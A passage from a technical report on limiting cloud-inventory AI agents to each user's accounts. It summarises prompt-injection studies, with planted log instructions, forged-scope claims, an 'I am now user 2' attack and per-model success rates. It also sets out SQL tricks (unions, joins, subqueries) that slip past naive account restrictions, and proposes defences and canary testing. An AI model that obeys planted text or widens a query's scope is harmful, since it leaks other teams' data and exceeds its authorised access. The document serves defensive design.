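Forged access scope is probably the technique most relevant to an inventory agent. The bucket description that recommends searching `organizations/123` contains the same sort of claim and reaches the model in the same way. Another technique in the study fills a session with harmless requests until the agent stops following its rules. It succeeded on 24% of payloads against BigQuery and on up to 64% against the open-source agents. An agent told to stay within one account could similarly stop following that instruction after reading several hundred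 asset records, although nobody has tested this on an inventory.

### Instructions hidden in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and repair faults. Shah wrote 42 payloads and stored them in real Amazon services. Of these, 32 contained a hidden harmful command, and the other ten were ordinary errors for comparison. Many of the attacks looked like routine maintenance notes. One was a permission error with advice, "per SOP-2847", to attach a powerful access policy to a production role. The test program intercepted the agents' commands before they could run.

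Shah tested eight models under three prompts, with five trials for each payload. In the "active" prompt, Shah told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" prompt added a rule against making any fixes, and the "encouraged" prompt added an instruction to make them directly. The table shows how often the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word.

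| Model | Active prompt | Passive prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The planted text may still have influenced Sonnet despite its score of zero. In 19.4% of its active trials, Sonnet issued a dangerous command of its own while investigating or fixing the fault. Some models also ran dangerous commands when there was no attack. Llama did so in 44% of the trials with ordinary errors, so its 86.2% partly reflects a general readiness to run whatever it reads. The "encouraged" prompt made five of the eight models more likely to run a planted command that would let an attacker execute code, but Llama less likely.

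Microsoft's security filter caught one of the 32 attacks, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of tool calls. But Shah found that the filters detected the same payloads once he removed the surrounding log format.

These filters could easily miss a description planted in an inventory record too. Like a log entry, the record surrounds the planted text with timestamps, identifiers and names that the cloud provider generated, and it reaches the model through the provider's own service.

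Logs are easier to plant text in than inventories, however, because an outsider can often do it just by causing an error, while an inventory usually requires permission to create or edit assets. People also expect to find repair instructions in logs.

The biggest difference is that Shah measured harmful commands, while an inventory agent can do harm just by reading. The passive prompt worked well because it forbade fixes, but it would allow a search of the whole organisation, which is not a fix. Shah also proposes a safeguard that approves reading automatically and requires a person to approve changes. That makes sense for a repair agent, but it would approve every leaking query in the invented organisation.

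### Agents with other tools

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which measured how often planted instructions made agents misuse their permissions. The researchers ran 500 attacks on each of four models in each of two agent designs. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose one step at a time, and 79.05% of the time when it wrote a plan first. Models were more likely to recognise an attack that would destroy data or disrupt infrastructure. An over-wide inventory query does neither, so models may be less likely to recognise it. The averages come from carefully crafted attacks and don't describe ordinary use.

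*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) tested agents running on one model, GPT-5.1, in four synthetic scenarios, with ten runs before adding simple protections and ten after.

| Scenario | Protection | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agent has a command line it doesn't need | Remove unneeded tools | 40% | 0% |
| Repository file contains planted instructions | Filter the text | 90% | 50% |
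| Passwords and keys are within the agent's reach | Remove them | 100% | 0% |
| Script sends secrets to an outsider | Check scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% |

Filtering text was the least effective protection, which fits Shah's results. For an inventory agent, the equivalent of removing the keys would be giving it an identity that can read only the engineer's account. But ten clean runs are weak evidence, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time would pass all ten about one time in eighteen. Goel says the experiment illustrates the risks and doesn't estimate how common they are.

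### Results for four database defences

Pedro and colleagues built four defences and tested them against their own seven attacks. For the first three, they report only whether the defence stopped a given attack.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Measured cost or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check each query and allow only reads | All four attacks that changed or deleted data | 0.7 milliseconds per query |
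| Rewrite each query to cover only the user's own rows | Copying the whole user table; the "user 2" attack | 1.87 milliseconds per query |
| Put the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Copying the whole user table; the "user 2" attack | No time given; longer prompts cost more |
| Use another model to inspect results for planted instructions | Both attacks through planted text | Caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, at 0.43 seconds per check |

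Allowing only reads would do almost nothing to protect an inventory, since every query there is already a read. Rewriting queries is much more promising because it restricts the rows even when the model writes a query that is too wide. Putting the user's data in the prompt could work for the engineer's nine buckets, and perhaps for brief records of all her 120 assets. This would remove the need for a wide query, but the agent could still send one if it kept its inventory tool.

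The inspecting model, which the researchers call an LLM guard, caught all but about five of the 1,120 prompts, and an earlier check on 150 harmless results produced no false alarms. It did far better than the filters in *LogJack*, perhaps because it received the user's question as well as the results and had instructions to look for database attacks. This result needs more caution, however, because the test contains many similar attacks. The researchers made many of the prompts by having a model expand the set their analysts had written. They also did not report how the guard performs against someone who rewrites a prompt each time it fails. The guard looks for planted instructions and not for data outside the user's scope, so it would not detect the engineer persuading the agent to list all 300 buckets if none of their records contained an instruction.

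### How a team can measure its own agent

A team can measure its own agent's leak rate, which none of these studies can provide. One way is to plant assets that must never appear in a given user's results. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used the same idea to test whether agents disclose exact markers. It tested two very small models, so its method is more useful than its results. In the invented organisation, a tester could create buckets with random names such as `canary-7f3a91` in several of the other 39 accounts. If one of these names appears during a test run as the engineer, the agent has leaked data.

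The tester should search tool call results as well as the final answer, because a model can receive 291 names from other accounts and mention none of them. The planted assets should vary in type and labels, because a planted bucket won't reveal a query that leaks virtual machines, and an asset without an `env` label won't reveal the query with misplaced brackets that returned 1,503 assets. To test for attacks as well as accidents, the tester can put a misleading description on an asset in the engineer's own account, where the agent will read it during ordinary work.

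A more thorough method is for the test program to record each response and compare every returned asset's account with the list of accounts the user may see. This catches leaks that don't include the planted assets, but it requires an account number for each row, and some queries don't return one. The bucket query from AWS Config returns only `resourceName`, so the program would have to run the same filter again and request `accountId` too.

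The test must also include ordinary questions with known answers, such as one that should return only the engineer's nine buckets. Otherwise, an agent could pass by returning nothing. Wang and colleagues found that DataInterpreter scored well mainly because it often failed to connect to the database.

Models can give different answers to the same question, so the tester needs many runs. Suppose 300 independent runs produce no leaks. If the agent leaks with probability p on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

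```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this bound. A two-sided 95% interval, the kind that Shah reports, gives a slightly higher limit of 1.2%. If one of the 300 runs leaks, the one-sided bound rises to about 1.6%. Even a bound of 1% may be too loose for a busy agent, because it allows up to ten leaks a day at 1,000 daily questions. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

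The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and repeated runs of the same question often aren't. In *LogJack*, GPT-4o resisted one obvious payload in all five trials and obeyed a disguised one in all five. If a tester runs 30 questions ten times each, and all ten runs of a question give the same result, the test has only 30 independent observations and its upper bound is 9.5%. Running 300 different questions once each is therefore much better than running 30 questions ten times each.

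The result also applies only to the mix of questions and planted texts in the test. If 30 planted descriptions are each tested ten times, and one causes a leak every time while the others never do, the overall leak rate is 3.3%. An attacker who discovers that description can use it every time, so the tester should report the rate for each planted text as well as the average.

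## Whose permissions the query runs with

The bucket query with no account condition returned 300 buckets because the agent's identity could read all 300. If the agent sends the same query with credentials that can read only the engineer's account, the inventory returns her nine buckets and leaks no others, even though the filter is still wrong.

### Reachable scope and possible damage

In the notation above, the leaked assets are (M(f) ∩ R) \ I, where the backslash means "excluding". An empty filter matches everything, so queries under one identity can leak at most R \ I, however badly the model writes them. An operator can calculate the size of R \ I from a list of permissions before deploying the agent, without estimating how often the model will make mistakes. The size is 4,080 assets for the shared agent identity and zero for an identity that can read only the engineer's account.

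Real permissions are rarely that tidy. Suppose the engineer once worked on two other projects and nobody removed her read access to their accounts, which hold 100 and 110 assets.

| Identity behind the query | Assets it can read | Outside the intended scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shared agent identity | 4,200 | 4,080 |
| Engineer, with leftover access to two accounts | 330 | 210 |
| Engineer, with access to her own account only | 120 | 0 |

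These are upper limits, and most bad queries will leak far less. The count also gives every asset equal weight, although a list of the 16 publicly readable buckets in other accounts could do more harm than the names of a thousand idle disks.

### What each service checks

Google's search checks the caller's permission on the requested scope, not on each asset within it. The Go documentation for an early beta of the service, *package asset*, states that callers can search all the resources in a scope even if they lack the `.get` permission needed to read each one directly, and that a similar rule applies to access policies. The current reference, Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.asset.v1*, no longer includes this statement but still describes only a check on the scope.

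This is a deliberate convenience for administrators, but it means that running the query as the engineer may not be enough. If someone once gave all engineers search permission on the whole organisation to help them find things, her own permissions let her search 4,200 assets, even though she can't open any bucket outside her account.

Listing assets is a separate method from searching them and has finer permissions. Google Cloud's *Roles and permissions* explains that an administrator can let a caller list only certain types of resource, such as disks, whereas search has a single permission for all types. Access policies need their own permission. These options limit which kinds of asset a caller can see and in how much detail, but not which accounts they come from. An agent that can list only buckets, but across the whole organisation, can still leak 291 of them.

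Google's MCP server for the inventory needs permission to search both resources and access policies, so an agent that only answers questions about buckets also gets access to records of who can do what. Google Cloud tells administrators to grant the necessary roles on the project where they want to use the server. If they grant no access beyond that project, a search of `organizations/123` should fail.

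Azure Resource Graph checks whether the caller has read access to the assets themselves. A caller using its web interface supplies a list of subscriptions. Microsoft says the service returns results from those the caller can access, without indicating that others are missing. It returns an error only if the caller can access none of them. Even a subscription the caller may read can be missing if an administrator added it after the caller signed in.

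This behaviour prevents leaks but can mislead users. Suppose an auditor with access to 30 of the 40 accounts asks which buckets are public, and the agent reports none. The auditor may conclude that the whole organisation has no public buckets. An agent should therefore state which accounts its answer covers, and the program around the model can supply that list more reliably than the model can.

Microsoft's *Understanding the Azure Resource Graph query language*, in its edition for Azure in China, says that a query that specifies no subscription or management group covers all resources available to the user. These include resources that other organisations have delegated through Azure Lighthouse, a service that lets an outside provider manage its customers' subscriptions. If an agent at such a provider omits the scope, it could expose one customer's assets to an employee assigned to another.

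When an AWS Config query uses an aggregator, however, the caller reads copies of the source accounts' records, which AWS stores in the account that owns the aggregator. A caller with permission on the aggregator can therefore read the records of every account it covers without any rights in those accounts.

AWS's sample policies show how an administrator can allow a group of users to query one aggregator and deny them another, but none restricts a user to certain accounts within an aggregator. AWS's *SelectAggregateResourceConfig* lists the inputs for running a query as the aggregator's name, the SQL text and some paging settings, so within an aggregator only the query text can limit which accounts are searched.

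Both example aggregators in the AWS samples collect data from the same three placeholder accounts, so a user who lost access to one aggregator could read the same records through the other. The sample policy that allows access also includes permission to change or delete the aggregator, which a read-only agent doesn't need. AWS's ready-made read-only policy allows queries on all resources, so an agent with that policy in one team's account can query that account, but an agent with it in the central account can query every aggregator there.

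An operator could instead create an aggregator for the engineer's account alone and give the agent access only to it. Aggregators cost nothing extra, but 40 of them would take some administration. According to AWS's *Authorizing Aggregator Accounts to Collect Amazon Config Configuration and Compliance Data*, every source account must authorise an aggregator built from individual accounts. The widest option, an aggregator for a whole organisation, is the easiest to set up because it needs no authorisation from member accounts.

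The next table shows what happens if the agent sends the bucket query with no account condition and with an organisation-wide scope where the service accepts one.

| Permission held by the identity | Result |
|---|---|
| Google: search on the engineer's project | Request rejected |
| Google: search on the organisation | 300 buckets |
| Azure: read access to the engineer's subscription | 9 buckets, with no warning that others exist |
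| AWS: query the organisation's aggregator | 300 buckets |
| AWS: query an aggregator for the engineer's account | 9 buckets |

### The confused deputy

The inventory checks the agent's permissions, not those of the person asking, so David C's comparison of a language model to a confused deputy applies directly. Google rejects a search of `organizations/123` if the engineer sends it with her own credentials. But if she asks the agent to run the same search, Google accepts it because the agent uses its own credentials, and the request need not identify her.

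Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* warns that agents on Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for workplace assistants, are prone to such attacks if they use their own identities. The problem is more common than the word "attacks" suggests, because an honest question has the same effect when the query is missing a condition.

Running the agent with the user's permissions prevents users from exceeding those permissions, but it protects much less against text planted by someone else. Suppose the head of security, who can read all 4,200 assets, asks about the engineer's account, and a bucket description there contains an instruction to search the whole organisation. If the agent follows the instruction, the search succeeds because it runs with her permissions. She is allowed to see the results, but they are outside the scope of her request, and an attacker could collect them if the agent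 can also send messages or open web pages. Users with the widest permissions are therefore the most valuable targets for planted text.

### The user's identity or the agent's

An agent that runs with the user's permissions keeps the limits the organisation has already set. When the engineer changes teams and an administrator updates her access, the agent's access changes too, so nobody has to maintain a second set of rules. Results also differ correctly between users, so the engineer gets nine buckets and an auditor gets 300, even if the model writes the same query for both.

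But the agent also inherits every excess right she has. Her leftover access to two accounts may have done no harm for years because she had no reason to open them, but an agent can read them in a second by leaving a condition out of its query. Google Cloud also warns that an MCP client using a person's identity has the same permissions as that person on all resources. These may include rights to change or delete resources, which an agent answering questions doesn't need. The logs attribute the agent's actions to the user, so the engineer could appear to have searched 210 assets she never asked about.

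For production systems that use its MCP servers, Google recommends a separate identity for the agent, with only the permissions it needs. The operator can then limit what the agent does and find its actions in the logs. This is good advice for an agent with one narrow job. But an agent that serves all 40 teams needs to read all 40 accounts, so even its minimum permissions cover 4,200 assets, far more than any one engineer should be able to read.

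Google's page on the AI Agent Authenticator seems to give the opposite advice, since it recommends that most Gemini Enterprise agents act with the user's authority. The two recommendations are easier to reconcile if the choice depends on who starts the work. An assistant that answers a person's questions can use that person's access, but a scheduled check needs its own identity because no user is involved.

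If an interactive agent uses its own identity, something other than the inventory has to enforce the differences between users' permissions. The operator can fix the account in code, or deploy a separate agent for each team with access only to that team's account. Separate agents reduce the gap to zero in the running example, but they take more work to manage. In Google's agent identity system, an agent that replaces a deleted one gets a new identifier, even if it has the same name and code. An administrator must then grant its permissions again and remove the old grants by hand. An operator with 40 agents may be tempted to use a single grant on the whole organisation instead.

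Microsoft's SRE Agent investigates faults in Azure systems. An administrator can give it access to individual resource groups, which are collections of assets within a subscription. Microsoft's *Manage permissions* also describes an optional step that gives the agent read access to every resource in a subscription. This saves adding groups one at a time, but everyone who can question the agent may then get answers drawn from the whole subscription.

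Using the user's identity on Azure also has a smaller, practical benefit. Resource Graph limits how many queries each user may send, so colleagues who share one agent identity probably also share one query limit.

### Tokens that carry both identities

A delegated token is a temporary credential that lets an agent act for a particular user without receiving the user's password. The AI Agent Authenticator can supply one when a company's staff sign in through an outside identity provider:

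1. The Authenticator sends the engineer to her company's normal sign-in page.
2. It receives proof of her identity and exchanges this for a Google access token that represents her.
3. Gemini Enterprise forwards the token to the agent.
4. The agent attaches the token to its request, and Google checks the engineer's permissions.

The model doesn't choose the identity, so a persuasive message can't give the engineer an auditor's permissions. This protection depends on the program attaching the right token to each session. If a bug attaches another user's token, the inventory will return that user's assets.

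Google's newer system keeps the agent's identity as well. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* distinguishes the user, the agent and a delegated identity that combines them. The agent uses its own identity to obtain a stored token for the user, and when it acts for that user, the logs show both identities, so an investigator can tell whether the engineer ran a search herself or the agent ran it for her.

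However, the overview lists delegation for external tools such as Jira and GitHub, and the agent's own authority for Google Cloud services. An agent that follows this pattern would query the inventory with its own permissions. Google's guide to its MCP servers describes another option, in which a client can access the same Google Cloud resources as the signed-in user, within the OAuth scopes the user has approved.

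An OAuth scope defines what kind of action a token allows. The scope for the inventory's MCP server covers viewing, editing and deleting inventory data but does not specify any accounts. A delegated token with this scope can therefore reach all 330 assets the engineer can read, including the 210 she no longer needs.

To remove more of those assets, the organisation has to combine the user's limits with the agent's. Suppose an agent serves the engineer's department and its identity can read ten accounts with 1,000 assets. These include her own account and the old project with 100 assets, but not the old project with 110.

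| Permissions that decide access | Assets reachable | Outside the intended scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's only | 1,000 | 880 |
| Engineer's only | 330 | 210 |
| Either is enough | 1,110 | 990 |
| Both are necessary | 220 | 100 |

Requiring both identities to have access leaves the smallest gap, which is 100 assets in an account that both can read but the engineer doesn't need. No combination of their permissions can exclude the unneeded account, so an administrator still has to remove her old access or restrict the query to her account.

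The SRE Agent comes closer to the "either" rule. Microsoft says the agent first checks whether its own identity has the necessary role, and asks to use a person's permissions only if it does not. Only an administrator of the agent can approve that request, so most users will never add their own rights to the agent's. But because the agent checks its own role first, most reads depend on the agent's own permissions. A user who can chat with the agent but can't open an asset in Azure would probably still get an answer about it.

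An agent can support delegation and still use its own wide permissions for every inventory query. In Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to user and company data, agents can hold either delegated permissions or their own. Microsoft Graph is separate from Resource Graph. A buyer should ask which identity appears in the inventory's log when an ordinary user asks the agent a question.

Google also has a control called a Principal Access Boundary, which limits the resources an agent can reach regardless of its other permissions. It could keep a departmental agent within its ten accounts even if someone grants it too much access by mistake. Before relying on this, an operator should confirm that the boundary applies to inventory searches, for example by running one that should fail. The boundary is also the same for every user of the agent, so it can't give the engineer and a colleague on another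 team different access.

### Caches and shared conversations

All these permission checks happen when the agent queries the inventory, so none of them run if it answers from a stored copy instead.

Many programs cache recent results to save time and money. Suppose an auditor asks an agent which buckets are public, and the agent caches the 18 results under the text of the query. If the engineer then asks the same question, the agent gives her all 18 from the cache, although her own permissions would return only two. The inventory's log has no record of the 16 leaked buckets, because the agent didn't send a query to answer her.

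A cache that matches questions instead of queries can also return the wrong results, because two engineers can both type "Which storage buckets do I have?" and need different answers. The operator can prevent both errors by storing results separately for each user. The entries should also expire quickly, because otherwise someone who lost access at noon could still get the morning's results.

Shared conversations can expose information about assets to other users in the same way. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* says that a user with the SRE Agent's Reader role can view conversation threads but cannot chat with the agent. Administrators set the agent's access to Azure separately from these roles. If the head of security asks in a thread for a list of every public bucket, a Reader may be able to read the reply, unless the product also checks the Reader's access to those assets.

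Long-term memory is harder to control because the agent may store a conclusion instead of the original records. After helping the auditor, it might save a note that the payments team's archive bucket is public. Weeks later it could use the note to answer the engineer, and the note may contain no account number for a filter to check. Keeping a separate memory for each user avoids this but makes the agent less useful to a team that wants to share what it has learned. If the memory must be shared, the program should store the source accounts with each note and load the note only for users who can currently read all of those accounts.

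The canary buckets described earlier can test for these leaks if the tester first signs in as an auditor and asks a question that returns the canaries, then signs in as the engineer and asks the same question. A test that used only the engineer's login would miss a leak, because the cache would contain no other user's results.

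## Setting the scope in code instead of in the model's filter

An agent that serves all 40 teams under its own identity can read 4,200 assets, so the inventory's permission check won't limit the engineer's queries to her 120. The program between the model and the inventory has to enforce that limit. It can try to influence or correct what the model writes, or it can set the account itself instead of letting the model choose it.

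The table rates six defences against the four ways a filter can match too much. "Closes" means nothing the model reads or writes can expose another team's assets by that route. The ratings follow from how each defence works, not from tests on inventory agents.

| Defence | Inserted value | User's request | Planted text | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No effect | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
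| Pattern check on the query text | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Typed filter in which the model picks the account | Closes | Little effect | Little effect | Reduces |
| Restriction added to the parsed query | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes |
| Scope set from the user's session, outside the query text | Closes | Closes | Closes | Closes |
| Check on every returned row | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |

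The order is roughly from weakest to strongest, except that the row check comes last because it is a backstop for the others.

### Instructions and pattern checks

An instruction such as "only return assets from account 111122223333" is easy to add and prevents some accidental errors, but the "I am now user 2" attack got past such an instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that the model should never be the security control.

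A pattern check is code that searches the query text before the query runs. For example, it might require the engineer's account number to appear somewhere in the text. This check would stop the bucket query with no account condition, but it would approve the filter with misplaced brackets that matched 1,503 assets. It would also approve `account != 'mine'`, which matches exactly the 4,080 assets she should not see, and a query that mentions her account only in a comment. A developer can add a pattern for each of these cases, but SQL offers many ways to write the same condition, and an attacker needs only one that the patterns miss.

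### What GROUND measured

The best evidence on checking queries before they run comes from GROUND, Sasidharan Pillai's system for business databases. Its main test has 100 questions about invented car-dealership data. The system should respond to 82 of them with a query and decline or ask for clarification on the other 18. Each question comes from one of four invented users, such as a manager who may see only the West region.

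Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions in four set-ups. The simplest provided only the table definitions. The second supplied descriptions of relevant tables and columns, and the third approved definitions of business terms. The fourth, GROUND, added the user's access rule and code that checks each query. If a query fails, the program lists the faults and prompts the model to fix the query or decline, up to three times.

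One question from the West manager was "What was service revenue last month?" With only the table definitions, the model wrote a query like this, simplified here:

```
SELECT SUM(labour + parts)
FROM repair_lines JOIN repair_orders JOIN calendar
WHERE month = '2026-06-01'
```

The query adds up revenue from every region and leaves out the dealer table, which records each dealer's region. GROUND's version joined that table and kept only dealers in the West region.

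The next table shows how often the final query broke the access rule. The second test used 271,718 real vehicle-safety complaints and added a rule that each manufacturer's analysts could see only complaints about its own vehicles.

| What the model received | Invented data, 100 questions | Real data, 40 questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Table definitions | 78% | 33% |
| Relevant table and column descriptions | 53% | 25% |
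| Approved business definitions | 35% | 33% |
| GROUND | 0% | 0% |

The three comparison set-ups gave the model the user's identity but not the access rule. Their rates therefore measure how often a model fails to work out an unstated restriction, not how often it disobeys a stated one. In the first test, a query also broke the rule if it included inactive dealers, so the 78% and 53% rates probably overstate how often data crossed from one region to another. The 35% rate is more reliable because the queries in that set-up included all the other required conditions.

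GROUND's result of zero is partly due to its design, since the same checks decide which queries may run and later score them. The test on real data gives some independent support, because Sasidharan Pillai wrote the correct queries by hand. GROUND reproduced the right values on all 40 questions, and a missing restriction would have changed many of those values.

The access rule in GROUND's prompt probably prevented many violations. The checks sent back queries for only 9 of the 82 answerable questions, so at most 11% of first drafts broke the rule. An instruction can therefore be quite effective against accidental violations.

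A third test used 40 harder questions. Many contained undefined business terms or misleading names, and some asked for data beyond the user's scope. GROUND had no access violations in three runs with each of four models. This is weak evidence of how GROUND handles SQL written to evade its checks, which rely partly on text patterns. Sasidharan Pillai acknowledges that the checks may miss violations in such SQL.

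### Typed filters

With a typed filter, the model fills in a form instead of writing a query. The tool accepts only certain fields, operators and values, and ordinary code builds the query from them. The engineer's agent might send this:

```
{
  "asset_type": "bucket",
  "conditions": [
    {"field": "region", "operator": "equals", "value": "eu-west-1"},
    {"field": "env",    "operator": "equals", "value": "prod"}
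  ]
}
```

If the developer's code joins every condition with AND, the model has no OR to group wrongly. If the code also checks each region against a fixed list, it rejects a value that contains a quotation mark and an extra condition. Free text, such as a name, still needs to be passed as a parameter or carefully escaped.

This closes the inserted-value route. Whether the other routes stay open depends on whether the model or the code chooses the account. If the model fills in an account field on the form, a false claim or a planted description can lead it to enter another team's account number. Making the field required keeps the model from leaving it blank, but the model can still enter the wrong account. The example above has no such field, so the code has to supply the account.

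### Google's asset tools

Google's MCP server for Cloud Asset Inventory uses typed fields, but how it handles scope varies by tool. According to Google Cloud, `analyze_iam_policy`, which works out who can do what on which assets, accepts only a project as its scope. Google Cloud's page for the underlying web method also lists folders and organisations, so the narrower limit belongs to the MCP tool. The tool that exports the analysis has the same limit, according to Google Cloud's overview of the server.

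| Statement in Google's documentation | What it does |
|---|---|
| The scope of an access analysis must be a project | Limit for the server to enforce |
| If the request names no project, confirm the scope first | Request to the model |
| Select a particular resource only if the user asks about it | Request to the model |
| The `parent` of `list_assets` may be a project, folder or organisation | No limit beyond the caller's permissions |

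The scope field is declared as plain text, so it could hold an organisation's name, and the limit works only if the server rejects that name. There appears to be no published test of such a call, but an operator can easily try one. The request to confirm the scope is much weaker because it is part of the description that the model reads, and the server cannot check whether the model asked anyone.

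Even if the server enforces the limit, the model still chooses which project to analyse. An agent with access to all 40 accounts could cover them in 40 calls. With the right permissions, it could also use `list_assets` to read every access policy in the organisation and do much of the analysis itself. The project-only limit therefore mainly guards against a single call that is accidentally too wide.

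A saved query does not lock the scope either. `analyze_iam_policy` accepts a saved query's name, but the fields in the model's request override the saved values.

The export tool carries another risk because it writes results to a storage bucket or a BigQuery dataset. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against combining sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out in one agent. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need the export tool, so its operator should leave it out.

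### Restricting every table reference

A team may want the model to write free-form queries, in which case code has to add the account restriction before each query runs. The obvious method is to paste it on the end. Suppose the model's filter asks for buckets or production assets:

```
type = 'bucket' OR env = 'prod' AND account = 'mine'
```

SQL evaluates the AND first, so the restriction applies only to production assets. The filter matches the 80 production assets in the engineer's account and 300 buckets. Six assets are in both groups, so the total is 374, of which 291 belong to other teams. Putting brackets around the model's part of the filter would reduce the total to the correct 83.

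But pasting in the brackets as text is not enough, because the model's text can close them early. If the model writes `type = 'bucket') OR (env = 'prod'`, the result is:

```
account = 'mine' AND (type = 'bucket') OR (env = 'prod')
```

This matches 1,503 assets again. The program should instead start by parsing the model's filter into a tree of conditions. A filter with an unmatched bracket will not parse, so the program rejects it.

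Brackets also protect only one condition, while a full SQL query can read the inventory several times. In the following examples, all asset records are in a table called `assets`, and the program has added the restriction at the end. A union stacks the results of two queries:

```
SELECT name FROM assets WHERE type = 'bucket'
UNION ALL
SELECT name FROM assets WHERE type = 'disk' AND account = 'mine'
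```

The restriction belongs to the second query, so the first still returns all 300 buckets.

A join matches rows from two tables, or from two copies of the same table:

```
SELECT b.name
FROM assets AS a JOIN assets AS b ON a.network = b.network
WHERE a.type = 'machine' AND a.account = 'mine'
```

This lists everything on the same network as one of the engineer's machines. The restriction covers copy `a`, but the names come from copy `b`, which includes other teams' assets.

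A subquery is a query inside another query, and it can leak information without returning a single wrong row:

```
SELECT name FROM assets
WHERE type = 'bucket'
  AND (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM assets
       WHERE type = 'bucket' AND public = 'yes') > 10
  AND account = 'mine'
```

The inner query counts public buckets in the whole organisation. There are 18, so the outer query returns the engineer's nine buckets. If there were ten or fewer, it would return nothing. She can work out the exact total by changing the 10 and running the query again, even though every row she receives is her own.

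The solution is to restrict the table everywhere it appears in the query. In an example from Pedro and colleagues, their rewriter replaces a table of all users with a subquery that selects only the current user's row. In the invented organisation, every occurrence of `assets` would become `(SELECT * FROM assets WHERE account = 'mine')`. The inner count above would then be 2, the number of public buckets in the engineer's own account.

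A complete rewriter follows these steps:

```
accounts = accounts the signed-in user may see
tree     = parse(the model's query)        # stop if this fails

for each construct in tree:
    if it is not on the permitted list: reject the query

for each reference to an asset table, at any depth:
    restrict that reference to accounts

for each condition the model wrote:
    put brackets around it

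rows = run(query written out from tree)

for each row in rows:
    if its account is missing or not in accounts:
        discard the response and alert the operator
return rows
```

The permitted list should exclude multiple statements, and functions and views that read other tables. It should also exclude any table that doesn't record an account, because the program can't restrict it by account. The last step can't check queries that return only totals, because their results don't include an account, so the program must either refuse them or rely on the earlier steps.

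The rewriter for AWS Config can be much simpler because the query language is more limited. It must still parse the model's condition, for the reason above, but the only change it has to make is to put the account condition in front of the model's bracketed condition.

The parser is the main weakness. Databases handle comments and quotation marks differently, so a parser may interpret a query differently from the database that runs it. Generating the final query from the parse tree, instead of editing the original text, removes many of these differences. HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL* warns that determined attackers may still find unknown flaws, because SQL is complex and each database has quirks. HeimdaLLM promotes this kind of query checking, so its warning is more persuasive than its favourable rating of the method.

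HeimdaLLM also recommends giving each user a separate copy of the data they may see. The program could copy the engineer's 120 records into a small database and let the model run any query there, since no query could reach another team's records. HeimdaLLM describes such copies as complex to maintain, but 120 records in one table are much easier to copy than a large application's database. Answers would miss changes made since the last copy, which may be acceptable for labels but not for a check on whether a bucket is currently public.

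### Setting the scope from the user's session

Most inventory services make rewriting unnecessary, because they take the scope as a separate argument, such as Google's `parent`. The program can fill in this argument from the user's session, the record of who has signed in, and leave it out of the tool definition that it gives the model:

```
The model supplies:    asset_type, content
The program sends:     parent      = "projects/" + session.project
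                       assetTypes  = [asset_type]
                       contentType = content
```

The model can't choose another project because it has no field for naming one. The project is also in a separate argument, so an inserted value can't override it the way one did in the earlier region template. The project must come from the sign-in system, because a project number taken from the conversation would be as easy to change as a filter.

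On AWS, the separate argument is the name of an aggregator, so this works only if each user has a suitable aggregator. Otherwise the program has to rewrite the query.

A team that connects its agent directly to Google's server can't remove `parent`, because Google defines the tool. The team can instead put its own program between the agent and the server, or use a policy engine, which allows or denies each tool call according to written rules. Rittenhouse and Johnson call denying tool calls by default the most critical pattern for securing agents, and they name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as suitable engines. But a rule that permits `list_assets` without checking `parent` also permits it for `organizations/123`, so the rule has to compare `parent` with the user's project.

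The central advice in the guidance introduced by AWS's *Agentic security* is to limit each query to the user's permissions when the agent retrieves the data, using the company's existing access system. The program should then filter the results before they reach the model. A user's agent shouldn't get any record that the user can't get through the normal interface. This is sensible expert advice, but not an experimental result. *Agentic security* also promotes AWS's own security products.

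If the engineer's own access is too wide, her agent's will be too. Rittenhouse and Johnson would also let an agent take low-impact actions without a person's approval when confidence is high, so an operator should judge the impact of an inventory search by the accounts it covers.

If the model generates a request for a wider scope, the program should reject it openly. Silently narrowing the search could mislead the engineer, just as Azure's incomplete results could mislead the auditor.

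### Checking the returned rows

Before the program copies any returned records into the model's context, the last defence checks that each record's account is one the user may see. This check works regardless of why the query was too wide, so it can catch a leak caused by a bug in the rewriter or by an aggregator that covers more accounts than anyone realised.

Each record from `list_assets` can include the information needed for this check. Google Cloud documents an `ancestors` field that lists the asset's project, any folders and the organisation. Google's example identifies the project by number, not readable ID, so the program may need to convert one to the other. For AWS Config, the program must add `accountId` to the query's returned columns. It should treat a record without an account as a failure, because otherwise the model could bypass the check by omitting the column.

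The check misses leaks that don't appear as rows from outside the scope. The query for service revenue returned one total for all regions, without showing which regions contributed to it. The subquery about public buckets returned only the engineer's own records. A record in her account may also contain a reference to something outside it, such as another team's service account.

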